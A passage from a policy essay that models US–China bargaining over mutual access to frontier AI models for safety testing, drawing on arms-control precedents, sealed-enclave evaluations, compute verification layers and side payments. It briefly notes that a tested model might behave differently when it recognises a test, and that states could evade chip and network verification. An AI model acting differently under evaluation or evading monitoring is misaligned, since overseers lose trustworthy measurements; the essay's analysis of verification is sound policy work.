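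The leader would refuse this exchange without a payment. But if the trailer paid it something worth between 0.006 and 0.034, both would be better off than before. This assumes that the payment can be valued on the same scale and does not affect the race. Some payments would meet these conditions, but others, such as advanced chips, would not. The leader would need no payment if access raised S slightly further, to about 0.927 or more.

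Adding the two payoffs together gives

total = S × (2 − W)

which does not contain D. When access narrows the gap, it moves value from the leader to the trailer without creating any. All the joint gain, 0.028 in the example, comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. R. Harrison Wagner, a theorist whose argument *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes up, holds that all gains in bargaining between states are relative, because they bargain over things such as territory that one side can have more of only if the other has less. In this model Wagner's description fits the lead but does not fit safety, which both states can have more of at once.

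If an exchange of model access does not make the race safer, the trailing state gains exactly what the leading state loses. The smallest payment the leader could accept would then equal the trailer's whole gain, so no payment could leave both states better off.

### Adding concern for the rival's payoff

So far each state has considered only its own payoff. To see how Grieco's concern affects the bargain, suppose each state subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own. At k = 0 it ignores the rival's payoff, and at k = 1 it cares only about the difference between the payoffs. Grieco's coefficient c is on a different scale, where c = 1 corresponds to k = 0.5, and k comes close to 1 only when c is extremely large.

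| Concern for the rival's payoff (k, the same for both) | Smallest payment the leader would accept | Largest payment the trailer would make | Room for a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | None |

As k rises, the leader demands more because it wants compensation for the trailer's gain as well as its own loss, and the trailer offers less because every payment strengthens its rival. At k = 1, the least the leader will accept equals the most the trailer will pay, 0.020. That payment leaves both exactly as well off as before, so neither has a reason to sign.

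The room for a deal disappears only if both states care this much. If the leader's k were 1 and the trailer's were 0, payments between 0.020 and 0.034 would still suit both. In general, some room remains as long as the product of the two k values is less than 1. The US government has talked far more about keeping its lead than about shared safety with China, so the leader's k seems more likely to be high than low. China's k may be lower, but its officials say less in public about how they weigh American gains.

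A payment of about 0.020 leaves each state 0.014 better off, so neither gains on the other, and both should accept it at any k below 1. This illustrates Fearon's second condition, that relative gains block the deal only if the states can't find a payment that evens them out. But the payment has to be large. The trailer must hand over nearly three fifths of its gain to even the gains out, compared with about a sixth to satisfy a leader that ignores the trailer's payoff.

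Without any payment, concern about the rival makes the leader much harder to satisfy. At k = 0.5, the leader would agree to let its advantage shrink to 0.8 only if access raised S from 0.90 to about 0.964, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by almost two thirds. At k = 1, even complete safety would not be enough.

There are good reasons to doubt that k is this high. The leader in this model already cares about its rival's progress when k is zero, since a stronger trailer is more likely to win and leave the leader with only 1 − W. Powell had this kind of concern in mind, one that arises from the contest itself. Adding a large k counts the same worry twice, unless the state also wants its rival to do badly as an end in itself. A high k also has a strange consequence at D = 1, where a trailer with k above about 0.67 would be better off if the risk of catastrophe went up, because it expects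 to lose a safe race and a disaster would at least hurt the leader more. Few governments could hold that preference for long, because the disaster would happen to them too.

Lieshout's article suggests that k may change as well. He argued that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs. If he is right, a leader that is far ahead could be less concerned about an unequal exchange, but would become more concerned as the exchange narrowed its lead.

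### Different assumptions about the gap and the danger

Whether the leader gains from access depends on how much access changes D relative to how much it raises S. The table holds W at 0.6, and every case starts from D = 1 and S = 0.90, with k at zero.

| Effect of access | D after | S after | Leader's change | Trailer's change | Payments that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.006 | +0.034 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
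| Gap barely moves | 0.95 | 0.92 | +0.011 | +0.017 | None needed |
| Gap halves | 0.5 | 0.92 | −0.043 | +0.071 | 0.043 to 0.071 |
| No gain in safety | 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.022 | +0.022 | None possible |
| Race becomes more dangerous | 0.8 | 0.88 | −0.038 | +0.010 | None possible |

As a rough rule, the leader breaks even if access adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe for every 0.1 it takes off D. If access barely changes the gap, the safety benefit alone is reason enough for the leader to want it. A capped test of a model already on sale would probably meet that condition, since resellers give Chinese developers far more output than evaluators could collect. But such a test might not make anyone more careful, in which case it would have almost no value to either state. Exchanges that cover unreleased models are the most likely to change how governments behave,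 but also the most likely to narrow the gap.

In the last row, learning about each other makes the race more dangerous, as some of the race models predict when two hostile states discover that they are close. The trailer still gains a little because its better chance of winning outweighs the added risk, so it might press for access that leaves the two states worse off overall. The leader would be right to refuse, whatever compensation the trailer could rationally offer.

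The leader's gain or loss also depends on W. With the figures in the main example, the leader gains without payment whenever W is below about 0.46, because losing a safe race is then not so bad. At W = 1 the leader loses 0.023 and would need a payment four times as large as before. A leader that believes the first state to build very powerful AI will permanently dominate the other should therefore ask for a much larger payment than one that expects the benefits to spread.

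The worked example may understate the value of access because it treats a catastrophe as no worse than getting nothing. In the contest that Roussel and colleagues describe, a catastrophe also carries the cost C, which in the simple model subtracts (1 − S) × C from each state's payoff. Raising S from 0.90 to 0.92 is then worth another 0.02 × C to each state. The leader's loss of 0.006 becomes a gain once C exceeds about 0.3, that is, once a catastrophe is more than about a third as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity would put C far above this. At k = 0.5, C would have to be about 2.3 for the leader to accept access without payment.

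### Inputs that nobody can measure

The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones does not determine D. A six-month lead might give the United States a 55% chance of winning or a 95% chance, depending on how long the race lasts and how much luck it involves. W is equally uncertain because observers disagree about what winning would mean, and there is no past contest of this kind from which to estimate it. Each government's view of what defeat would mean also depends on how it expects the other to behave after winning.

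There is at least some evidence for the level of risk. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% figure with surveys of researchers in mind. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5%. The 15% figure falls within this range, but no survey produced it, and the survey questions cover different outcomes.

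Disagreement about the level of risk matters less than disagreement about how much access would change S. If S started at 0.85 and access raised it to 0.87, the leader would lose 0.005 and the trailer would gain 0.033, almost the same as in the example. No survey has asked researchers how much mutual testing would reduce the risk. In the example, the leader wants payment if access raises S by 2 points but would accept the exchange without payment if it raised S by 3. Nobody could forecast the effect of a testing agreement that precisely, and a few years without a catastrophe would not show whether the agreement had helped.

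Outsiders cannot observe the value of k either. A government might turn down an unequal deal because it cares about relative gains or because it doubts that the deal would make anyone safer, and the refusal would look the same in both cases. According to the 2024 essay, much of the debate over relative gains got stuck on this point because scholars were comparing assumptions about preferences that they could not test.

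The two governments could make a deal without agreeing on these figures, as long as each believed it would be better off. A leader confident of staying ahead could accept mutual access without payment, while the trailer expected to catch up because of it. But because each side's estimates are private, the leader would have reason to overstate how much the tests would reveal, and the trailer to understate what it would learn.

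Even with full information, the states would have to agree on one of the payments that would suit both. In the main example these range from 0.006 to 0.034, and the two states prefer opposite ends of that range. Fearon argues that this kind of disagreement can delay a deal that both sides want, and that the problem gets worse when they expect the deal to last, because better terms are then worth holding out for. He suggests that the early Cold War arms race may have continued partly for this reason, with Washington and Moscow both paying for weapons while they disagreed over the terms for stopping. On his reasoning, a single trial exchange of one model from each side should be easier to agree on than permanent access, even if permanent access would reassure them more.

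## Limiting what access reveals

In the worked example, the leader wanted payment because access narrowed its lead, and needed none when access barely changed it. The two states could therefore try to design the tests so that the trailer learns how dangerous the leader's models are but little that would help it catch up. Arms treaty negotiators have faced much the same problem for a century and have seldom solved it.

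### The transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states so rarely agree to limit weapons when both would save money by doing so. Inspectors with enough access could catch almost any cheating, but they would also see things unrelated to the treaty that their government can use in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore needs enough access to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

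In their model, a state under inspection keeps its promise not to arm if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance that inspectors detect secret arming in a given period, λ is the chance that the arming succeeds in that period, G is the cheating state's gain if it succeeds, k is the cost of trying, and S is what the two states save by avoiding a race. The factor δ is the weight given to the next period relative to this one.

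Take some invented numbers. Two states have a total of 20 to share. A race would leave the inspecting state with 9 and the other with 10, so S is 1. Secret arming that worked would give the cheat 17, so G is 7. With k at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the model gives these limits:

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a period | Chance of detection needed | Most that inspections may add to the inspecting state's 9 |
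|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.41 |
| 15% | 93% | 0.06 |

The middle column assumes that inspections reveal nothing beyond the cheating itself. The last column comes from a second condition in the model, that the two states together must not be able to get more than 20 by openly breaking the deal. When secret arming works faster, inspections must be closer but leak less other information. AI probably belongs near the lower row, since a developer can improve a model within months in a data centre that looks like any other.

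Coe and Vaynman's Iraq case shows both sides of the trade-off. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had agents among the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A leading AI state might also have innocent reasons for refusing to show a model, and its rival might misread the refusal.

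Britain resisted inspections of its forces between the world wars for the opposite reason, fearing they would reveal how weak it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A trailing AI state might have the same worry. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Open-weight models are somewhat similar, since the leader can examine them without anyone's permission.

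The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 comes closest to a solution. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final terms allowed inspectors at one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others. The Soviet leadership also came to see inspections as less dangerous, after concluding that its generals opposed them mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

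These cases are more persuasive about how the mechanism works than about how often it occurs. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how often the trade-off prevented a treaty. Political upheaval may matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can help rivals reach agreement, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

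Limiting what an AI test reveals is harder than limiting what a missile inspection reveals. A sensor could confirm a missile's type without revealing its design, because the two are separate facts. A test of whether a model can break into a power station gives the trailing state the assurance it wants, but a positive result also shows that such a model is possible.

### Whether advanced AI is an exception

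Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the trade-off but think that a treaty against building superintelligence could escape it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that a race for it would then be so dangerous that each state would prefer to hold back if the other did. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other 0. (For the argument to work the racer must get the 2, although the printed table seems to have it the other way round.)

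If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, inspections would need to provide only modest confidence in the rival's restraint, so the states could choose inspections that reveal little. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50%.

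Katzke and Futerman also expect little to leak. Satellites can already detect the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need, and a state could keep its training computers away from those that run its military AI. Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe (2023). *Dual Use Deception* argues that arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses is easiest when inspectors can tell the military version from the civilian one and when the technology is not yet part of the wider economy. A superintelligence project would probably meet both conditions.

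Today's models meet neither, and Katzke and Futerman say that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Their optimism therefore applies to a ban that inspectors could enforce by watching buildings, and much less to a rival state's testing of a general-purpose model that companies and armed forces already use. Their advice to separate things before the inspectors arrive still helps, because a developer could host the test on computers that hold only the model.

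### Five ways to run the tests

The table lists five arrangements. Only sealed environments have had a published trial on a commercial model, so the account of the other four is inferred from how model tests work and from arms control.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What still leaks, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped queries on the host's premises | Visiting evaluators and their questions | Scores, perhaps notes | The model's abilities to the visitors; the questions to the host |
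| Neutral evaluator | Both models and both sides' questions | An agreed finding for each government | Everything to the evaluator's staff, and to any spy among them |
| Sealed computing environment | Encrypted model, encrypted questions | One agreed answer | The answer to whoever receives it; everything to anyone who can defeat the hardware |
| Results without models | Nothing from the other country | Each state's scores for its own models | Whatever the scores imply, to the rival |
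| Unequal depth | Black-box queries to the leader's model, deeper access to the trailer's | Thin findings for the trailer, fuller ones for the leader | The leader's abilities to the trailer; the trailer's methods and flaws to the leader |

A cap on queries limits distillation, but it also spoils the test, since 10,000 exchanges might cover only 20 of AISI's hacking problems. The host could instead limit what visitors take away. Suppose they run 1,000 problems and leave with only the number solved. That number has 1,001 possible values, so it contains about 10 bits of information. A list showing which problems the model solved would contain 1,000 bits, less than a short text message. Either is useless as training data compared with 10,000 saved answers, which might contain 50 million tokens.

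The visitors would still remember what they saw, and a clever way to break into a widely used program is easy to remember. The host could hide the model's answers and show only whether each attempt worked, but then the visitors would have to trust the host's grading. They would also have to trust that the host was showing them its best model.

A neutral evaluator would remove some of this mistrust if one existed. According to Coe and Vaynman, a third party works only if both states believe that it will report violations honestly and that the rival cannot infiltrate it. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq, failed the second condition. Britain's AISI has tested both American and Chinese models, but it does some of that work jointly with CAISI, so Beijing would have reason to doubt its neutrality. Any neutral team would also hold both sides' secret questions and a record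 of what the strongest unreleased models can do, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

### Sealed environments

A sealed environment replaces the neutral team with a chip that neither side can look inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The enclave signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using secret numbers that the chip's maker built in. Each side compares this fingerprint with that of the software both have approved. If they match, the model's owner sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs only the approved code, releases the result to one or both sides, as agreed, and then shuts down.

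Either side can hide parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In the pilot, Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, on a single NVIDIA chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, tested the model with questions that no model had ever seen, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested it with its own private questions. Two years earlier, in 2024, a trial of the method had used GPT-2, a very old model, and only five questions. Models with trillions of parameters would need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

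AVERI had to take several parts of the pilot on trust. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its source and check that they got the same result. Google's own service also verified the chip's signature. AVERI accepted these limits, but a Chinese government team probably would not. The guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, and in the pilot these were Google, Intel and NVIDIA, all American firms. The US government would be just as wary of an enclave on Chinese chips.

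The model's answers also left the enclave for AVERI's staff to decrypt and judge. The pilot therefore protected Google's weights and AVERI's questions but would not have stopped an evaluator from keeping the answers. To prevent that, a program inside the enclave would have to grade them. Grading is fairly easy for hacking, where an attack either works or fails, but much harder for advice on making a weapon, where experts may disagree about how good the advice is.

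In principle, the output could be very small. Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want an enclave to tell them who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Two governments could run the same problems on both countries' models and learn only which did better, or whether either had passed an agreed level of danger. They would have to fix the questions in advance, because a state that could keep changing the threshold could find the other model's score out of 1,000 with ten yes-or-no answers, by halving the range each time.

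### Results only, and unequal depth

If each government tests its own country's models and sends the other its scores, no models, weights or test questions have to cross the border. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would be a step in this direction. From scores alone, the trailing state could learn little except that some ability exists. But scores can still reveal more than the sender intends, since a sudden improvement on chemistry problems may show where a developer has been putting its effort.

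An exchange of test results has an obvious weakness, since either side could misreport them. The leader can check by downloading an open-weight Chinese model and rerunning the tests, as CAISI did when it reproduced two of Z.ai's results. The trailing state cannot do this with an American model that nobody outside the United States can use. An exchange would therefore give better assurance to the leader, which needs it less.

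Giving the two sides different depths of access would reduce what leaks. The leader might offer black-box queries to a withheld model and ask in return for the trailer's training records, or for a look at the weights of a closed model. Such a trade looks unfair to the trailer, though a similar imbalance already exists. American evaluators have white-box access to the models that Chinese firms publish, while their Chinese counterparts get black-box access at best. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage and pressed the Soviet Union to accept inspections, whereas the openness in AI has come largely from Chinese firms.

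The trailing state might accept limited access to an otherwise withheld model if it badly wanted to see that model. But with only black-box answers, it couldn't be sure whether a refusal showed inability or good safeguards, or whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. The leading state could make refusals easier to interpret by switching off the filters, but each answer would then be more valuable to the trailing state, so the leading state would have to be stricter about what evaluators took home.

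### Checking that the right model took the test

A host can defeat all five arrangements by presenting an old or weakened model. To catch this, the visitors need to know what the host's computers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways, or layers, of finding out. They are meant to check rules on very large projects, which run thousands of AI chips for months, without exposing models, data or code.

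| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but rivals may not trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked record traffic between chips and compare it with declared uses | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
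| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun part of the declared work | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Nearly ready; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready; people may lie well |
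| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Already in use; effectiveness uncertain |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, once fully built, could verify compliance without the others. They draw on published research and 18 expert interviews, but their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. They also expect that cheaters could evade the chip and device layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people are the most available, but limiting what they reveal is hardest. An interviewer who asks an engineer which model finished training last month may also hear how the team trained it.

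The technical layers have advanced a little since. The Google pilot is an early test of the first layer, but it covered only one enclave and could not show what else Google was running. For the second, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world instead of between its chips. This would avoid attaching a device to each server and would not require processors that both sides trust. The recordings would provide raw evidence of what the computers did, but verifiers would still need to establish separately that the activity matched what the host had declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such research could also guide evaders, and that others could use the tools for harm.

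Even a complete set of layers would leave a gap that matters for model tests, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips but a small team can use a finished one on far fewer. Inspectors who watched only large-scale computing might learn that a stronger model existed but miss what the state was doing with it.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

Bucknall and colleagues asked more broadly how risky it is for rivals to work together on AI safety research at all. They name four risks: joint work might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. The table summarizes their reasoning about these risks in four areas of research.

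| Area | More dangerous AI overall | Help to a rival | Exposed secrets | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Unlikely, since most work confirms known facts | Small if both sides already know the facts | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A partner may hide a back door in the tool |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of subject | No direct route, though states may bend standards in their favour |
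| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because general tools speed up all research | Possible, but the rival's progress is easier to see | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, though a hard test can become a target | Real if partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance | Serious for cyber and weapons tests | Joint tests may need privileged access to models |

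They favour verification methods and protocols. Verification mostly strengthens confidence in a claim already made, such as how much computing a training run used, so a partner learns less new information. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory using only approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Partners could develop the tools in public and reward anyone who finds a back door. Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, record what both sides already know.

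Evaluations are harder to share without revealing too much, partly because the techniques testers use to get the best from a model can also improve it for its users. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a way to raise test scores, and developers now build it into some reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues add that cooperation on evaluation and infrastructure is still worth considering, and that tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk than tests for hacking.

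Mutual access to models is a form of joint testing, so it falls mainly in their harder category. But they did not try to measure the benefits of each area, and the low-risk areas may also have little value. A shared definition of an incident, for example, would give Beijing no information about what an unreleased American model can do. Verification methods are the more promising of their two choices for an exchange of access, because reliable methods would make every arrangement described above safer to accept. Scientists in the two countries can also build on existing working relationships. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

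### Two nuclear precedents

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's weapons scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but a dispute over how to verify the size held up its ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, and how the governments then agreed to explode one device at each site while both teams measured. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

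Each side gave the other months of access to a secret test site. By June, 34 American technicians were working at Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists had been present in Nevada during three earlier tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The hosts still kept some information secret. When the Americans set off two devices that month, officials said their combined force was below 150 kilotons but kept the exact size of each classified. The Americans also revealed their measurement method, CORRTEX, which works out the size of an explosion from how fast its shock wave crushes a buried cable. They flew 130,000 pounds of equipment for it to the Soviet site, according to the captions in the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

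The United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX for routine use. On the day of the second explosion, the Reagan administration said it believed the experiments had shown that the method was effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The administration had an interest in saying so, and could hardly have had time to study that day's results. The treaty's ratification two years later is better evidence that both governments were satisfied. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

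In a similar AI trial, each side would test one agreed model from the other country, so that both could compare methods before deciding on anything larger. The nuclear experiment was easier because both states had long experience with the bomb, so neither had to fear that the visitors would catch up by watching. The size of an explosion is also a single number, which does not show a visitor how to build a better weapon. The experiment therefore supports narrow measurements between near equals, but it is weaker evidence for cases where the trailing state could learn from the leader.

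Permissive Action Links, the nuclear locks whose basic design the United States shared with the Soviet Union, are the better precedent for an unequal relationship. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for this account, mention nothing that the Soviet Union gave in return. The United States benefited from a lower risk that someone would set off a Soviet weapon without orders, which threatened Americans as much as Russians. It learned little about Soviet weapons, since sharing a lock's design doesn't require seeing how the other side uses it.

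A leading AI state could similarly share a safeguard or a test that it wanted its rival to use. The trailing state would get a safer model, and the leader would face less danger from that model without giving access to its own models. But this would not reassure the trailing state about the leader's models, and a state that feared a hidden breakthrough would still want to see them.

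## Side payments to the side that gives more

Query limits and sealed computers could reduce what the trailing state learns from the leader's model, but it would probably still learn something. The leader may therefore want a side payment, something of value that one party gives the other to make an otherwise unattractive deal acceptable.

### Which state should pay

A side payment has to persuade whichever state would otherwise refuse the deal, and that isn't always the state that reveals more. Which state would refuse depends on what each expects to happen without a deal.

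If Beijing formally repeated the reported request for Claude Mythos Preview without offering a model of its own, China, as the trailing state, would owe the United States compensation. It could pay money, hand over a developer's training records, or give American evaluators two weeks of access to its next open-weight model before publication, about as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

The leader pays the trailer instead when the leader mainly wants to inspect the trailer or hold it back. The table adapts the worked example to that case. Without a deal, the trailer catches up a little, which cuts the leader's advantage D to 0.8. With a deal, the trailer stays where it is and both states take more care.

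| | No deal | Trailer agrees to stay behind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage (D) | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Chance of no catastrophe (S) | 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| Leader's payoff | 0.733 | 0.772 | +0.039 |
| Trailer's payoff | 0.527 | 0.516 | −0.011 |

Although the race is safer, the trailing state ends up worse off because it has given up its chance to catch up. The leader would need to give it at least 0.011 to make up for this, and could give more than three times that and still be better off.

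Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sketch a future in which inspection falls mostly on the United States, while China may get older models or economic benefits. It makes sense for the United States to provide both access and benefits if China has accepted that it will stay behind. China would then need inspections to check that the United States was not abusing its lead, and the benefits would compensate China for what it had given up.

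Scher and Thiergart do not settle how large the payment should be, because they leave benefit sharing and enforcement outside the scope of their report. They point out that the United States might not need international cooperation, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead. If Washington believes these measures can hold China back, it will not pay much for China's consent.

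### What could serve as payment

The table gives a rough judgement of five possible payments, based on how each would work between the United States and China.

| Payment | Would the receiver value it? | Can the payer deliver it in stages? | Does it change the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The United States, only a little; China, more if it could buy chips with it | Yes | Little, while chips remain hard to buy |
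| Chips or computing time | China, very much | Yes | A lot, if China can train models with them |
| Older models | China, if they are better than its own | Yes, one model at a time | Yes, if they are new enough to be useful |
| A share of economic benefits | Either, if it believes the promise | Yes, year by year | Indirectly, since the receiver may spend it on AI |
| Safety tools | Somewhat, though the giver benefits too | Yes | It makes the race safer, but some tools also improve models |

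#### Money

Money could easily cover the cost of hosting tests. AISI estimated that one long run with a leading model costs $85, so 1,000 runs would cost $85,000. It would be much harder to set a price for what the visitors learned. Leaked information would also hurt the company that built the model, while the payment would presumably go to its government, so an American developer might oppose an exchange even if it paid the US government well.

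Paying for inspections is a more promising use of money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two states pause their most advanced AI development and pay for monitoring to catch a secret restart. Each state signs only if it gains more from the pause than it pays for the monitoring. In the paper's example, each gains 1.5 and pays about 0.86 for enough monitoring to deter cheating at the start.

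If monitoring cost the trailing state twice as much as the leader, the trailing state would face a cost of 1.72 and refuse. But the two states' costs would total about 2.6, so if they split the total evenly, each would pay 1.3 and still come out ahead. The leader would pay about 0.43 of the trailing state's 1.72, and the money would not make anyone's models stronger. However, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm a state may suffer from what inspectors see.

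#### Chips and computing time

In 2024 DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*. Chips are therefore the payment China would probably value most. The Trump administration has already framed one relaxation of its chip controls as a bargaining chip with Beijing, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*.

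Chips are also the payment most likely to undermine the deal. In Gan's main example, a state that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The pause works only if the other side has at least 6.9 months to detect cheating and respond, so a payment of chips on that scale would make the pause unworkable. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates of the two countries' abilities.

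The worked example gives a similar result for smaller payments. To even out the two states' gains in the case above using only chips, the leader would have to give enough to bring its advantage down to about 0.78, slightly less than the 0.8 it would have had with no deal. The leader would still gain from the safer race, but it would have given back all of the lead that the agreement was supposed to protect.

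The leader could limit this by paying with chips that run finished models but are poor at training new ones. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything outside it. Such a group could answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not share the large volumes of data that training across many groups requires. They think engineers could build these groups with minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need access to the site.

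Chips that could only run models, not train them, might suit Beijing. Chan (2026), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. But China's laboratories also need to train models, and DeepSeek's complaint was about advanced chips in general. A limit on training would make the payment safer for the leader but less attractive to the people who most want the chips.

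The leader could also rent China time on its own computers. It could cut off access if China broke the agreement, which it couldn't do with chips it had already shipped, but China would depend on its rival to keep the computers running.

#### Older models

An older American model is useful to China only if it is better than the best Chinese one. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States offers each of its models a year after release. China would gain nothing at first, because its own models would be six months ahead of the ones it received. Models offered three months after release would be useful immediately, but they would cut the American lead from six months to three.

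Year-old American models would become valuable to China if it agreed to stop building its own. If American models kept improving at a steady rate, the year-old ones would match China's after six months and then surpass them. China would then stay a year behind. Older models therefore suit a deal in which the trailing state accepts its position, as in Scher and Thiergart's scenario, much better than one in which both states keep racing.

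The leader would also have to decide whether to hand over the model's weights or only let Chinese users send it queries. If China had the weights, it could keep them, remove the model's safeguards and use the model to train others of its own. Query access would reveal less, and the leader could withdraw it, but Beijing already suspects Anthropic's models of surveillance and might not regard more access to them as a payment.

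#### A share of the benefits

The two states could also agree that whichever builds very powerful AI first will share the proceeds. The leader is more likely to win and therefore to have to pay, so equal promises would amount to a payment to the trailing state. In the original worked example, the leader has a 69% chance of winning after access. If both states promised to hand over a tenth of the prize if they won, the agreement would be worth about 0.035 to the trailer, at the leader's expense.

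If the trailer owes the payment, only the trailer should make the promise. In that example, it would have to promise the leader about 7% of the prize, payable if the trailer won, to even out the gains from access. But a state with a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to keep its word, and the loser might have no way to make it pay. The promise is most believable when the prize is ordinary tax revenue that both states can count each year, and least believable when it is dominance over the other state.

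Other proposals would have the two countries share the technology itself. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI and the law, published a commentary suggesting a joint US–Chinese laboratory that would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two governments would channel their AI investments into the laboratory and split the computing power for running models roughly equally. Because each would partly own the model, neither would have to pay for access. But if the American side brought most of the expertise, an equal split would be a large side payment to China.

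#### Safety tools

Safety tools are an unusual payment because, as with the nuclear locks, the giver benefits too. Beijing might reasonably say that it had received nothing it needed to pay for. But tools can reduce the need for payment. In the original worked example, the leader would have asked for none if the race had become slightly safer than it did.

Gan's model, which assumes that the trailing state builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, also supports side payments. In the model, a pause stops being workable after 18.9 months, but it would last until month 25.5 if inspectors could verify that both states were doing matching safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, so better inspection technology may be an even more useful gift.

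### What Plan A offers each side

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contains the most detailed proposal for dividing the gains. The group recommends, but does not predict, a US–Chinese deal in 2029 that slows AI development and delays superintelligence until 2040, which it calls Plan A. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him.

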